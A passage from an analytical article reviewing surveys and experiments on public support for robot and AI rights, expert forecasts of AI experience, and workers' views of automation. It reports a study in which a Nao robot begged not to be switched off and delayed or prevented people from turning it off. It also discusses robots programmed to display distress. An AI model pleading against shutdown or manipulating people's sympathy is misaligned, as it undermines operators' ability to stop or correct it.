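| Protection from cruel treatment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Free speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Life (not being switched off) | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Protection from cruelty was the only right that participants favoured on average, and its average score of 0.17 was much closer to neutral than to "somewhat agree". Lima and colleagues suggest that people reject pay for robots because they think of a robot as something its owner has already bought.

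The most persuasive cards gave examples of non-humans with legal rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River, and raised the average rating by 0.41. Cards about women, slaves and children, who have or had fewer rights than other people, raised it by only 0.13. No right moved from opposition to support. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that all the cards leaned towards rights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change would last if participants heard a counter-argument, such as Bryson's point that a robot has no money to pay its victims.

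Wording also affected support. Participants were more willing to condemn cruelty to robots than to say that robots have a right against it. They also preferred a statement that nobody may coerce AI programs to work over one giving the programs a right to choose their occupation. This is mildly encouraging for a robot welfare law that puts duties on people, as animal cruelty laws do. Calling pay a right, however, slightly increased support for it.

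A demographically representative sample of 164 US residents ranked the rights in much the same order as the Mechanical Turk users, who are not typical Americans. Maartje de Graaf and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022). Their 439 online respondents were more willing to grant robots the right to energy and software updates than the right to vote or own property. An owner would normally provide energy and updates anyway to keep the robot working.

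In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. The table shows how many agreed, somewhat or strongly, with statements about such a system.

| The system should... | US adults | AI researchers |
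|---|---|---|
| be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% | 48% |
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| have "computing rights", such as energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| have some civil and political rights, such as voting | 36% | 29% |
| act freely, outside others' control | 33% | 29% |
| be accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |

Support for protection was again higher than support for political rights, though the options did not include pay or property. Many more people wanted to hold the system accountable than to give it rights.

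Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of different groups for its own sake. About 43% of the public said it should for AI if it had subjective experience, compared with 49% for businesses and 91% for animals.

### Subservient but protected

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has repeated many of the same questions in its AIMS survey since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first round, which covered 1,232 US adults chosen to match the census. About 82% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain, and 59% supported welfare standards, but only 37% supported legal rights. These percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed and exclude those with no opinion, so they overstate firm support.

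In the same survey, 80% agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. Many respondents must therefore have accepted both subservience and protection from deliberate pain, which is roughly how the law treats working dogs.

The AIMS question closest to unpaid robot labour is about a global ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 47.9% support for the ban and 37.7% for legal rights. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the word "consent" may have lowered support, because people may not think it applies to AI. But some supporters may have been thinking of human jobs, and someone can oppose forced labour by machines without wanting to pay the machines.

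Opinion changed little between the first two rounds, although OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. In a second report with the same title, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared answers from 1,169 adults with those from 2021 and found significant changes in only nine of 93 measures. One change was that people felt more threatened by AI.

In the latest results, from late 2024, 66% of a representative sample of 1,099 adults wanted a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Support for a ban need not reflect sympathy for machines, since in the 2021 data people who were more cautious about developing sentient AI were no more concerned about how it should be treated. Pauketat (2026) mentions a further round in 2025 in her *2025 End of Year Summary* but gives no results.

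Results in the 2024 round also depended on the sample. When Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, support for the ban was lower, at 57%. The Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample on Prolific too, so their figures may understate how many Americans would protect an AI that could feel.

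### How likely researchers think AI experience is

For most of these questions, people have to assume that an AI can feel. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how likely such a system is to exist. Among AI researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median was 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The range of 25 to 30% that Rost cites in his criticism of the state bans therefore combines the researchers' estimate for 2034 with the public's.

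The answers varied widely around the medians. For 2034, a quarter of the researchers gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 60% or more. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't mention consciousness, so people with strong views on the subject had no special reason to accept. The answers are also two and a half years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

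Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that a system had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 65% for researchers and 67% for the public, far stricter than Bradley and Saad's view that even a 1% chance would create obligations. This threshold applies to a particular system, while the forecasts concern whether any such system will exist, so somebody who expects a conscious AI by 2034 may still think it very unlikely that a robot carrying totes is conscious.

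In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The survey covered only computer systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate of the probability that such a system would exist was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. These estimates are high for such a demanding definition, probably in part because the sample leaned towards people who take the subject seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. The experts expected that, within a decade of the first such system, there would be moderate public support for basic protection from harm but limited support for full civil rights. The public surveys found much the same order of preference.

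### Kicks, pleas and body shape

A human-shaped body is poor evidence that a robot has feelings, but it could still affect how many people want to protect it. In the experiment by Lima and colleagues, participants responded similarly overall whether the statements mentioned robots or AI programs. But they only read those words, and seeing a robot may have a stronger effect.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people recruited through Prolific one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a robot made by Unitree. Average self-reported anger was 3.0 for the spider, 4.2 for the two-legged robot and 4.1 for the Unitree robot. Guilt was also lowest for the spider, though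 the difference between the spider and the Unitree robot was not statistically significant. Software that analysed participants' faces detected the most anger among those who watched the two-legged robot.

Participants who saw the spider mostly discussed protection as a matter of property law. Those who saw the Unitree robot were more divided. Some compared its treatment to torturing an animal, while one asked whether we would protect a toaster.

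This is weak evidence about humanoids. The videos differed in the kind of abuse as well as the robot's body, so the taunts may have caused some of the anger. The paper also calls the Unitree robot humanoid in its methods but four-legged in its account of the written answers, so it is unclear which shape people were reacting to. Respondents to the AIMS survey showed more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for video game characters, which suggests that people care about what a system is as well as about its body.

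A robot's displays of distress can change what people do, at least for a short time. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues in Germany asked volunteers to switch off Nao, a small humanoid, after working with it. For 43 of them, the robot begged to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected. A review cited by Anthis and colleagues likewise found that people show more moral concern for AIs that look human or respond verbally to harm.

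A maker could therefore win sympathy for a robot that feels nothing by programming it to plead. Lima and colleagues suggest that robots could display pain to deter cruelty. Such displays would conflict with Schwitzgebel and Garza's principle that a machine should prompt reactions that fit its real moral status. They would also be dangerous in a warehouse if they made an employee hesitate to press the stop button.

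These experiments are about robots being abused or switched off, not about robots at work. A robot carrying totes looks the same in its eighteenth hour as in its first, so if long hours did make it suffer, people would not see anything that angered them the way a kick does.

### Workers beside robots, or replaced by them

Research on workers is more useful to unions. Kai Chi Yam and colleagues (2022) studied 118 engineers at an Indian carmaker and linked working with industrial robots to more burnout and rudeness at work, which they attributed to fear of losing jobs. The robots weren't humanoids, but the result fits the idea that automation can harm employees who keep their jobs.

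Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2019) found that people generally preferred a company to replace its workers with other people instead of robots. When they imagined losing their own job, they preferred to be replaced by a robot, apparently because they felt it reflected less on their own worth. Bystanders may therefore misjudge what a displaced worker minds most. Even so, the sixteen people who lost their work in the invented warehouse might not welcome the robots, since a less humiliating dismissal would still leave them without a wage.

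The public has also shown much more support for protecting workers than for paying robots. In a May 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 US adults, 85% said they would favour limiting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people, and 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. Those answers are old, from a time when few people had seen a capable humanoid. But the second question did mention a drawback of limiting machines, while most questions about robot rights mention no drawbacks.

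### Support that costs nothing

People can support protection for a sentient robot in a survey without giving anything up, so their answers may mean little in practice. Nine in ten Americans support protecting animals' welfare, but factory farming continues in the United States.

Politicians' views may also differ from those of survey respondents. More than a third of Americans in the AIMS survey supported legal rights for sentient AI, but Tennessee's House passed its ban on AI personhood almost unanimously. The two results can be consistent, because the survey asked about AI that can feel and the legislators were mostly worried about present machines. The survey therefore doesn't show that a third of voters would oppose such a ban. Nearly all these survey answers also come from the United States, so they are weak evidence of what Hyundai's workers in Korea or Schaeffler's in Germany think.

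A more useful survey would describe a robot like Digit and state what protecting it would cost. At Agility's listed rent, cutting the robot's working day from 18 hours to 8 would raise the cost of each hour's work from about $16 to $35. Researchers could ask whether people would accept higher delivery charges to cover the increase. They could tell half the participants that the limit was meant to spare the robot and the other half that it was meant to protect warehouse jobs.
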